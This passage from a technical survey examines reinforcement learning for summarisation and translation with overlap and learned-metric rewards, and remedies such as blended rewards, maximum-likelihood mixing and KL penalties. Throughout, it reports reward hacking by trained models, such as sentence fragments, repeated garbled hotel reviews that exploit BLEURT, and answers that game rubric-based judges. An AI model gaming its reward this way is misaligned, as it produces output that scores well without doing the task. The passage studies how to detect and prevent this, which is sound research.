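| ROUGE-L | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The fitted weights reduced ROUGE-L's share of the total weight from 33% to 23%, and readability rose by a full point. Yet the two blended models had almost exactly the same score on the fitted reward, 136.4. A higher combined score can therefore hide a loss in one of the qualities it is supposed to represent.

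The comparison with ROUGE-L alone is harder to interpret. The blended runs gave half the weight to the maximum-likelihood loss, while the ROUGE-L run apparently followed Paulus and colleagues, who gave that loss less than 0.2%. Some of the large gain in readability probably came from the greater weight on maximum likelihood.

If the learned metric is good enough, the overlap score may be unnecessary. Besides ROUGE-L, Li and colleagues trained models on BERTScore and on PrefBERT, their own 150-million-parameter metric. They built PrefBERT from about 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, each paired with a reference text. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers on the same scale:

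| Reward | 3-billion model | 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.47 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 3.79 |

PrefBERT nearly matched the general reward model, which is about 20 times as large and drove outputs to the length limit. Training with BERTScore left both models worse than they were before. Li and colleagues point out that ROUGE and BERTScore often give good and bad long answers similar scores. In a blend, such a score does little to separate good answers from bad ones, and raising its weight mostly adds noise.

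### Learned metrics have exploits too

A learned metric can fail badly as a training reward. When Yan and colleagues trained a model on BLEURT, a garbled hotel review and a near-identical version of it made up more than a third of the model's output on the test set. BLEURT scores the review 0.87 against the reference text "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". During this training, BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero.

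Yan and colleagues found a similar flaw in BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. The translation model learned to output "Mallorca!" repeatedly when given German sentences. They trace the BLEURT exploit partly to the translation data, which contained many hotel reviews. The translation model could easily produce such text, and BLEURT did not penalize it.

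Yan and colleagues removed the BLEURT exploit by training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET. They measured the variety of the output by its sentence entropy, which is low when the model keeps repeating the same sentences. Entropy was 6.58 bits after training on BLEURT alone and 11.55 after training on either blend. The maximum for the 3,003 test sentences is 11.55, so practically every translation was different. With the COMET blend, scores on COMET and on UniTE, a metric outside the reward, both rose by about 14.5%.

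Other exploits are less obvious. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking in their larger model's Yoruba translations, where COMET-22, which was not in the reward, fell slightly while chrF++ barely moved. COMETKiwi ranked Yoruba translations less well than LaBSE did, probably because its training data included little Yoruba. The reward used the same weights for every language, so COMETKiwi counted as much for Yoruba as for the others.

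A better judge does not fully solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study, trained models on medical and science questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. Weak checkers gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met, and the trained models increasingly exploited this as training went on. Stronger checkers reduced the exploitation but did not end it. Even with a strong checker, answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the criteria did not cover important kinds of failure. Judges that were not given the list preferred the model from before this training.

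### When two scores fail on different outputs

Blending works when the outputs that one score overrates get low marks from the other. Suppose a bad output is truly worse than a good one by $d$, and the two scores overrate it, relative to the good one, by $e_1$ and $e_2$. With equal weights, the bad output wins if

$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}>d.$$

If only the first score is wrong, its error must exceed $2d$ instead of $d$ for an exploit to work. Blending therefore makes exploits harder but still possible, and it doesn't help if both scores are wrong by the same amount.

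A fragment like "a man riding a horse on a" scores well on BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr. This probably explains why Rennie and colleagues got no better overall results from training on several overlap metrics at once than from training on CIDEr alone.

A low correlation between two scores is encouraging, but it isn't enough to justify combining them. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues justified combining LaBSE and COMETKiwi partly by a correlation of only 0.53 over 5,060 translations, but two scores can disagree about ordinary translations and still share an exploit. Highly correlated scores can also have different exploits. BERTScore and BLEURT are both built on the language model BERT, and they correlated at 0.82 or more in Yan and colleagues' experiments. BERTScore still removed the hotel reviews, presumably because it matches individual words and the reviews shared almost none with the reference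 texts. Combining scores can also improve agreement with people without improving the trained model, as averaging BLEU with a reward model did in BLEUBERI.

BLEU and COMET-style metrics differ in what they can detect. BLEU gives the hotel review no credit, while COMETKiwi can compare a fragment with the whole source sentence and detect that part is missing. Both may be too lenient about a single wrong detail, as BLEU was with the dog and the candle, and COMET was with names and numbers in Amrhein and Sennrich's tests. Where names and numbers matter, a program that checks them would complement BLEU better than another general quality score. Overlap scores and learned metrics probably also share a bias toward length, because ROUGE recall and some reward models both favor long answers.

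The audit can test for this before training. It can collect the bad outputs that do best on each score, including those found by an automatic search, and check how they do on the other score. It can then repeat the search against the blended reward, since some bad outputs may score moderately well on both parts without ranking near the top on either.

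## Mixing in the maximum-likelihood loss

Even with a blended reward, the policy is free to produce any string that scores well. Another remedy keeps the overlap reward as it is and adds the ordinary supervised loss to the training objective, so that every update also raises the probability of the reference text. This needs no new data, because anyone who trains on an overlap reward already has reference texts. Paulus and colleagues wrote the mixture for summarization as

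$$L=\gamma L_{rl}+(1-\gamma)L_{ml},\qquad L_{rl}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y)\big)\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $L_{ml}$ is the maximum-likelihood loss, $y$ is a sampled summary and $\hat y$ the model's greedy one. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984.

### What a weight of 0.9984 means

The supervised loss makes up more of the total than its 0.16% weight suggests, because $L_{ml}$ is much larger than $L_{rl}$. Paulus and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a correction for this difference in magnitude. If a model gives each token of a 53-token summary a probability of 10%, $L_{ml}$ is 122. $L_{rl}$ multiplies a similar sum by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which may be a few hundredths, and its positive and negative values largely cancel over many samples.

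The balance is easier to see in terms of what training maximizes on average. Write $y^*$ for the reference text and divide by $\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)]+\lambda\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\approx 0.0016$$

So $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that offsets a drop of one nat in the log-probability of the reference summary. The reference summaries in this experiment averaged 53 tokens. Halving the probability of every token in a summary of that length cancels a reward gain of $53\times\ln 2\times 0.0016\approx 0.059$, or 5.9 ROUGE points if the reward runs from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning alone gained 3.6 points of ROUGE-L. A policy that achieved this gain by halving the probability of every reference token would do worse on the mixed objective than the model it started from.

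### From MIXER to Google's translation system

Researchers first added the supervised loss for a different reason, to make reinforcement learning work at all. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks on BLEU and ROUGE-2, but never got plain policy-gradient training to converge from a random start. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, an untrained policy has almost no chance of sampling a sentence that earns a useful reward.

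The MIXER method begins with ordinary supervised training. It then applies the policy gradient to the last two or three words of each sequence and keeps the maximum-likelihood loss on the words before them. The boundary moves back two or three words at a time until the policy gradient covers the whole sequence. Compared with supervised training, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 for summaries from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU for translations from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU for captions from 27.8 to 29.16.

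This schedule offers little protection against degenerate text. It applies the reward first to the ends of sentences, where fragments form, and drops the supervised loss by the final stage. The summarizer trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU of 5.80, below the supervised model's 8.16, which was a warning sign. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was also very sensitive to the schedule and to settings such as the learning rate.

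Wu and colleagues trained Google's translation system with maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then maximized the expected GLEU reward plus 0.017 times the log-likelihood of the reference translation. Their $\lambda$ is about ten times that of Paulus and colleagues. They said they added the log-likelihood term for stability.

Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU of eight English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92. From English to German, BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data. Combining the eight French models gave a BLEU of 40.35 before reinforcement learning and 41.16 after. On a scale from 0 to 6, human raters gave the combined system 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after, and gave human translations 4.82. Wu and colleagues suggested that 500 sentences might be too few to show a difference, that the BLEU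 gain was small, or that BLEU did not match what raters cared about. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

The human ratings didn't collapse, which is consistent with the supervised term working as a restraint. But there was no run without that term, so it's unclear how much it contributed to the stability.

### The summarization experiment

Paulus and colleagues compared training on the ROUGE-L reward alone with training on the mixed loss. They first trained a summarizer with maximum likelihood on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, then continued training from that same model with each method. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced it.

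| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The mixed model lost more than half of the gain in ROUGE-L but had the best human ratings. Its lead over the supervised model is small, at 0.28 points on readability, and the paper gives no margin of error. Its lead over the model trained with reinforcement alone is ten times as large and hard to attribute to chance. A rule at test time kept all three models from repeating any three-word sequence, so the model trained with reinforcement alone had low readability even with those repetitions blocked.

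On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, the mixed model kept 94% of the ROUGE-L gain (43.10, against 43.27 for reinforcement learning alone and 40.41 for supervised training). That dataset had no human ratings, so it isn't clear whether the maximum-likelihood loss restrained the model less there or the reward did less harm.

The broken summary quoted earlier, which had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, shows what the raters objected to. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start a race in Bahrain. The summary opens with two good sentences copied almost word for word from the article. It continues with sentence fragments, starting with "Button has out-qualified.", and ends with "In. . . And. ." Many of the words in the fragments match the reference text, which says that Lewis Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" Nico Rosberg. The mixed model's summary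 of the same article was more readable and scored 44.00, while the supervised model's summary scored 41.58.

The mixed summary consists of whole sentences, but one of them makes the nonsensical claim that Button is a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The supervised model made the same kind of error. Mixing in the maximum-likelihood loss restored the sentence structure but did not improve factual accuracy.

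Paulus and colleagues expected the supervised loss to help because it trains a language model, and they thought language models capture readability better than ROUGE does. Scialom and colleagues later checked this against the same human ratings. The results were in the predicted order, though both rank correlations with readability were weak, at 0.13 for ROUGE-L and 0.21 for the score of a separate language model, BERT.

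### How the supervised term holds back fragments

At each position of the reference text, the maximum-likelihood update raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. If the reference continues "a man is riding a horse on a" with "beach", the update lowers the end marker's score, and lowers it more when the policy is more likely to stop there. The n-gram reward pushes that score up, because the policy still earns reward when it stops before an uncertain noun.

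A simple model shows where the two forces balance. Suppose that a policy has written "a man riding a horse on a" and goes on with probability $p$, and that going on lowers the expected reward by $\Delta$. The reference text goes on, so this choice contributes

$$-\Delta\,p+\lambda\log p,$$

which is highest at $p=\lambda/\Delta$, or at $p=1$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $\Delta$.

If the noun has a 30% chance of matching, stopping gives a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.714 and continuing gives 0.707 on average, so $\Delta$ is 0.0076. Training on the reward alone drives $p$ to zero. The policy finishes 21% of such captions with the $\lambda$ of Paulus and colleagues, and all of them with Google's $\lambda$.

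In a longer text a single word changes the score less, so the same weight goes further. For ROUGE-L F1, with a combined length of $N$ tokens for output and reference text and a chance $q$ that the next word matches,

$$\Delta=\frac{F_1-2q}{N+1}.$$

If a 53-token summary has an F1 of 0.355 against a reference of the same length, adding a word with a 10% chance of matching lowers the expected F1 by 0.0015. This drop is just under the weight $\lambda$, so the policy continues the summary. A weight that is far too small for captions can be about right for news summaries.

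This also suggests setting the weight $\lambda$ higher than the reward a fragment gains over the continued sentence, which the audit measures. In the worst case for the horse caption, where the noun never matches, $\Delta$ is 0.048. The model is crude because it assumes that what the policy learns from contexts in the reference text carries over to contexts it has written itself, which is where supervised training is weak.

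Mixing in the maximum-likelihood loss fails the scoring test because the fragment and the broken Button summary keep their high rewards. The supervised term doesn't even favor the complete caption "a man riding a horse", because the reference text continues after "horse".

The closest available evidence for the removal test is the run with reinforcement alone, which produced the least readable summaries. A stricter test would continue training the finished mixed model with $\gamma=1$. The analysis above implies that the fragments would come back, because mixing in the likelihood restrains the policy but doesn't change the reward.

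### When the weight is too small

Mixing in the maximum-likelihood loss can fail to prevent degenerate text. Scialom and colleagues report using the mixed loss in all their reinforcement-learning runs, but when ROUGE-L was the only reward, readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. Summaries tended to begin sensibly and drift into meaningless text as they got longer. ROUGE-L rose from 37.44 to 41.60, while ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30.

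They don't state $\gamma$ for this run, but the trade-off between ROUGE and likelihood makes a value near 0.9984 plausible. With $\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 1, and a gain of 4.2 ROUGE points would offset only a 4% fall in the probability of the whole reference text. With $\gamma=0.9984$, the same gain would offset a fall of about a third in the probability of every token.

If so, the same weight gave a readability of 7.04 in one experiment and 2.14 in the other. The two experiments used different model architectures and different raters, and the later model gained more ROUGE. Either way, 0.9984 isn't a safe default.

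For their rewards based on question answering, Scialom and colleagues tried $\gamma$ values of 0.9984 and 0.5, and 0.5 worked better. A lower $\gamma$ gives the supervised loss more weight, so more weight on that loss helped even with a better reward. Scialom and colleagues instead took the result as a sign that a better reward needs less help from the supervised loss.

### The same pattern with a different reward

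Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, found a similar trade-off without an overlap reward. Their model rewrote negative restaurant reviews as positive ones and the reverse. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the output had the new sentiment with the probability that a second model could reconstruct the original sentence from it. (They also tried BLEU for the reconstruction part, and it performed poorly.)

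The two models had no human-written pairs to learn from, so they made training pairs for each other by translating real reviews into the opposite style. Supervised updates on these pairs alternated with reinforcement learning and became rarer as training went on. Three annotators rated the outputs from 1 to 5, and an output counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on every criterion.

| Training | Style | Content | Fluency | Successful |
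|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Reinforcement alone | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

Reinforcement alone scored highest on style, which the classifier rewarded directly, and lowest on fluency, which was not rewarded. For example, a complaint about "slow and lazy service" became praise for "really great and great service". Adding the supervised updates brought fluency back to 4.31 but lowered the style score by 0.18 points. These updates used machine-made pairs, so even imperfect target texts can keep a policy's sentences fluent, provided they are real text.

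### Mixed losses in large language models

Large language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with no supervised loss in the second stage. Several recent papers combine the two again. Most address mathematical reasoning, where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct and broken sentences are not the main concern.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the supervised and reinforcement losses in one framework and argues that training on both together amounts to a single reinforcement objective. *SRFT* (2025) combines them in one stage, with weights that depend on the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) alternates stages of supervised training and GRPO. With an overlap reward, the GRPO stages would then have no supervised loss to counteract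 degenerate text, so a KL penalty would have to do so.

The closest relative of the older mixed loss is CHORD, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, tested on math and tool use:

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the maximum-likelihood loss on texts written by a stronger model. Its weight $\mu$ starts high and decays, so that the policy first imitates these texts and later explores. This reportedly gives better results than supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

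The formula matches that of Paulus and colleagues, with $\mu=1-\gamma$, but the weights don't carry over. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, $\sigma_r$. If sampled outputs and reference texts are about equally long, the exchange rate becomes roughly

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\,\sigma_r.$$

With a typical ROUGE spread of 0.03, copying $\mu=0.0016$ into a GRPO trainer would give a $\lambda$ of 0.00005, making the supervised part negligible. Matching the original balance requires a $\mu$ of about 0.05.

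Two other features of CHORD suit reasoning tasks better than training on overlap rewards. CHORD decays $\mu$, which weakens the supervised loss late in training, when policies often start to exploit a flawed reward. It also multiplies the supervised loss on each token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so that texts very unlike the policy's own don't disrupt it. But a policy that has learned to stop before the noun gives the correct noun a very low probability, and at $p=0.01$ this factor shrinks the correction to about a hundredth. A constant $\mu$ and a supervised loss without the $p(1-p)$ factor are probably safer for preventing fragments.

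### Putting the reference text into the GRPO group

The supervised signal can also come from adding the reference text to the GRPO group and training on it like the other members. The reference matches itself perfectly, so it gets the maximum BLEU or ROUGE F1 score of 1, and its advantage is never negative.

Suppose seven sampled outputs have BLEU scores between 0.30 and 0.40, averaging 0.35. Adding the reference text as the eighth member raises the group average to 0.43. The reference text gets an advantage of +2.6, and the sampled outputs get advantages from −0.1 to −0.6. The update contains $2.6\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which is the maximum-likelihood update with a weight of 2.6. *RL in Name Only?* makes the related point that, with rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's update reduces to weighted supervised learning on good and bad outputs. With overlap rewards, the weight on the reference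 text shrinks automatically as the sampled outputs' scores approach that text's score.

The extra member also shrinks the differences between the sampled outputs, because its high score inflates the standard deviation. In the example, the gap in advantage between the best and worst of the seven falls from 3.2 to 0.5. That dampens the reward for incidental wording, and for fragments too, but the order stays the same. These are the advantages of the horse captions under ROUGE-2, as one group of five and then with the reference text added:

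| Output | Without reference text | With reference text |
|---|---|---|
| a man is riding a horse on a beach (reference text) | – | 1.36 |
| a man riding a horse on a beach | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| a man riding a horse on a | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| a man riding a horse on a street | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| a man riding a horse | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| someone rides a horse along the shore | −1.81 | −1.85 |

Training still reinforces the fragment, less than half as strongly, and still suppresses the short complete caption. This version also fails the scoring test.

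*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* trained a 2-billion-parameter model that takes speech as input, using BLEU as the reward and adding one reference text to each group of seven sampled outputs. BLEU was higher than with ordinary GRPO on speech translation but lower on spoken question answering. The paper's explanation is that the starting model could already translate speech but had never trained on spoken questions, so the reference texts for question answering were further from its own outputs and made training less stable. Smaller differences between the sampled outputs may also have contributed, since GRPO learns mostly from those differences.

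Like CHORD's token weights, that setup corrects the policy least on the tokens where it most needs correction. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. The second probability is unknown for human-written text, so the paper set it to 1. The ratio is then just the current policy's probability for the token, so a noun with a probability of 5% gets a twentieth of the gradient that the plain maximum-likelihood loss would give it.

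In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for long-form writing and added the reference text to the group under a different reward, based on the probability a fine-tuned model assigns to each token. Including the reference text helped modestly. Without it, seven of nine benchmark scores fell and two rose slightly, with an average loss of 0.7 points and a largest loss of 2.9. Unlike overlap rewards, this reward doesn't guarantee the reference text the top score, because a model can assign higher probability to its own phrasing than to a good writer's. The reference text could then get a negative advantage, and training would push the policy away from it.

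### What the policy takes over from the reference texts

Every version of this remedy ties the policy to the reference texts, including their faults. In the CHORD experiments, the policy was a concise 7-billion-parameter model, and the training texts came from DeepSeek-R1, a much wordier reasoning model. When only $\mu$ controlled the mixture, the policy fully adopted the wordy style. Under supervised training alone on such texts, accuracy on a set of math problems first fell, then rose above its starting level, and finally slipped again as the model overfitted.

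The supervised term also makes translationese worse, because it reinforces the stiff phrasing that the overlap reward already favors. It makes good paraphrases less likely too, since raising the probability of one particular sentence leaves less for all the others.

So the remedy works best when the policy should match the style of the reference texts. A team that wants the fluency but not the style can instead use a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model.

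## Penalising distance from the starting model

A KL penalty, unlike the maximum-likelihood loss, needs no reference texts, only the frozen starting model. Training with it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the price of distance. An output that the policy writes a thousand times as often as the starting model has a log-ratio of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. In the usual implementation, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each token pays for its own log-ratio, while the reward arrives only at the end of the output.

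### The best policy under the penalty

The optimum has a simple formula. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all outputs. A KL distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$,

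$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

In the horse example, the fragment "a man riding a horse on a" scores 0.57 higher on ROUGE-2 than the paraphrase "someone rides a horse along the shore". Training multiplies the odds of the fragment relative to the paraphrase by 1.8 with $\beta=1$ and by about 300 with $\beta=0.1$. The multiplier is above 1 for every positive $\beta$, so the penalty can limit the shift towards the fragment but cannot reverse it.

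### How large β needs to be

Whether a multiplier of 300 does any harm depends on how rare the fragment was to begin with. The fragment overtakes another output when its lead in reward exceeds $\beta$ times the log of how many times rarer it was. Suppose the starting model writes the fragment a thousand times less often than each of these alternatives:

| Alternative | Fragment's lead in reward | Fragment overtakes when β is below |
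|---|---|---|
| the same caption finished, noun right 30% of the time | 0.0076 | 0.0011 |
| the same caption finished, noun always wrong | 0.048 | 0.0069 |
| a man riding a horse | 0.21 | 0.031 |
| someone rides a horse along the shore | 0.57 | 0.083 |

The penalty prevents broken endings much better than it protects paraphrases. Stopping one word early gains so little reward that the penalty outweighs it even with a small $\beta$. Literal wording gains much more, and the starting model already produces it readily. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of "a man riding a horse on a beach" against the paraphrase rise about 700-fold.

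Both numbers in this comparison are available before training. The audit gives the lead in reward, and the starting model gives the probability of each test string.

GRPO divides the rewards by their spread $\sigma_r$ but leaves the penalty as it is, so a coefficient of $\beta$ acts roughly like $\beta\sigma_r$ in the formulas above. With a typical ROUGE spread of 0.03, the former default of 0.04 in Hugging Face's trainer acts like 0.0012, barely above the lowest threshold in the table. To get the effect of 0.04, the coefficient would have to be about 1.3. The penalty is also weakest in groups whose scores are nearly equal. Dropping the division by $\sigma_r$, as Dr. GRPO does, avoids both problems.

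Another approach is to choose a target distance and let the code adjust $\beta$. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, used this rule:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\left(1+0.2\cdot\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\right)$$

Each adjustment changes $\beta$ by at most 4%. One of their setups had only 50 policy updates. If the code adjusts $\beta$ once per update, $\beta$ can grow about sevenfold at most, so its initial value still matters.

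### The two directions of KL

Minimising the maximum-likelihood loss also minimises a KL distance, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution that the reference texts come from. This loss pulls the policy toward the reference texts, while the KL penalty pulls it toward what the starting model writes. The policy comes second in the maximum-likelihood distance and first in the KL penalty, so the two penalise different mistakes most heavily.

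$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, with the policy first, penalises strange new text more heavily than $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ does, but penalises lost variety less. Suppose 1% of the policy's outputs are a garbled string that the starting model writes once in a million times. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is then about 0.08 nats, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ only 0.01. If the policy instead never writes half of what the starting model would write, and writes the rest twice as often, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is 0.69 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is infinite.

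GRPO code can mix up the two. The KL term in the GRPO objective, as Feng and colleagues write it for MT-R1-Zero, is the estimate

$$\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}-1.$$

Its average over the policy's outputs is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, as intended. But code that differentiates this expression on outputs it has already sampled gets a different gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\Big(1-\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

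So the logged number is one distance, and training actually reduces the other. For the horse caption the difference can be large. Suppose the starting model leaves one caption in a thousand unfinished and the noun is right 30% of the time. The table gives the share of captions that the best policy leaves unfinished, with $\beta$ in units of reward:

| β | Penalty on KL(π‖π₀) | Penalty on KL(π₀‖π) |
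|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.004 | 0.7% | 48% |
| 0.001 | 67% | 87% |

The last column nearly matches what the maximum-likelihood loss would give at the same weight. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) instead subtracted the plain log-ratio from the reward, which gives the gradient of the intended distance.

The penalty's sign is also worth checking, because the formula in the paper by Ramamurthy and colleagues has the two models swapped inside the log-ratio. As printed, it would reward a policy for moving away from the starting model. This must be a misprint, because their penalised policies stayed closer to the starting model than the unpenalised ones.

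### Experiments with overlap rewards

Ramamurthy and colleagues ran the broadest test of a KL penalty with overlap rewards. They used PPO to train a 220-million-parameter model on one score at a time, such as ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR or CIDEr, for tasks including news summarisation and translation. They judged those two tasks hard to hack under this setup.

When training began from the raw pretrained model, the policy learned to repeat parts of its input in two other tasks: writing a sentence that uses a given set of words, and describing cells of a table. The raw model was bad at these tasks, so the penalty kept the policy close to a model that produced nonsense, and copied words probably earned some overlap credit as well. Supervised training before reinforcement learning, with the penalty measured from the supervised model, reduced the copying.

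Human raters compared the penalized models with supervised ones on five tasks. They preferred the supervised model on two of them, although the model trained further with reinforcement learning scored higher on the automated metrics. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect reward hacking that the metrics didn't detect. They removed the penalty only in a separate experiment on sentiment, so it isn't clear how much the penalty helped with overlap rewards.

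Li and colleagues' GRPO objective also contains a KL penalty, but their ROUGE-L models still got worse. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least 4 out of 5 fell from 53.2% to 40.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 38.9% to 8.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The penalty's coefficient may have been too small. The penalty also does little to prevent generic answers, because a starting model already assigns generic text fairly high probability.

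Other projects combine an overlap reward with a distance penalty but don't focus on the penalty. *RL4F* (2023) trained a model to write feedback that helps a second model correct its output, using the mean of three ROUGE scores as the reward. *LamPO* (2026) adds ROUGE-L to a reward for correct answers in reasoning tasks, where an overlap score can do only limited harm.

Stiennon and colleagues provide an older comparison between ROUGE and learned reward models, without reinforcement learning on ROUGE. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-$n$, has a known KL distance from the model it samples from:

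$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 2,048 samples, this distance is 6.6 nats. Human preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. So even at a modest distance, selecting more strongly for ROUGE made the summaries worse.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives two reasons for using a KL penalty when training against a reward model. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and it keeps the outputs similar to those used to train the reward model. ROUGE has no training data, but its reliability also depends on which summaries it scores. It agreed with human labelers on about 57% of comparisons between the supervised models' summaries, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

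### The ablation in MT-R1-Zero

Feng and colleagues compared a penalty of $\beta=0.01$ with no penalty ($\beta=0$) in three runs of the experiment on their 7-billion-parameter translation model. Without the penalty, the outputs, including the model's reasoning, first got shorter and then tended to grow. The penalty restrained that growth. Translation quality improved about equally with and without it, and most of the improvement came before the outputs got much longer. Feng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 in their main runs so that the model could explore different lengths.

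The ablation provides little evidence about BLEU because its reward was COMETKiwi. Quality was also measured with COMETKiwi, so the comparison could not have detected a policy that exploited the metric. A second BLEU run, with a penalty, would have shown whether the penalty prevents the fall in learned-metric scores on Chinese-to-English translation.

### Reward against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting model. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, used those as the reward, and tracked the large model's score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the gain in true score under reinforcement learning followed

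$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at $e$ times that value. In terms of KL, the policy has lost everything it gained once it is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as far away as it was at its best.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

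Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the coefficient. At a given distance, the penalty raised only the score on the flawed reward. It also made the policy stop moving earlier, but stopping training early does that just as well. They caution that the result could be sensitive to their settings. If it holds for overlap rewards, a team could do without the penalty, save the model at regular intervals and keep the version that people like best.

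How far a policy should move from its starting model depends on how good the reward is. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) quantified this for reward models trained on $M$ human comparisons. With a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, so a budget much larger than $\log M$ gives no further gain. Overlap rewards have no counterpart to $M$, because adding reference texts doesn't stop them from favouring fragments.

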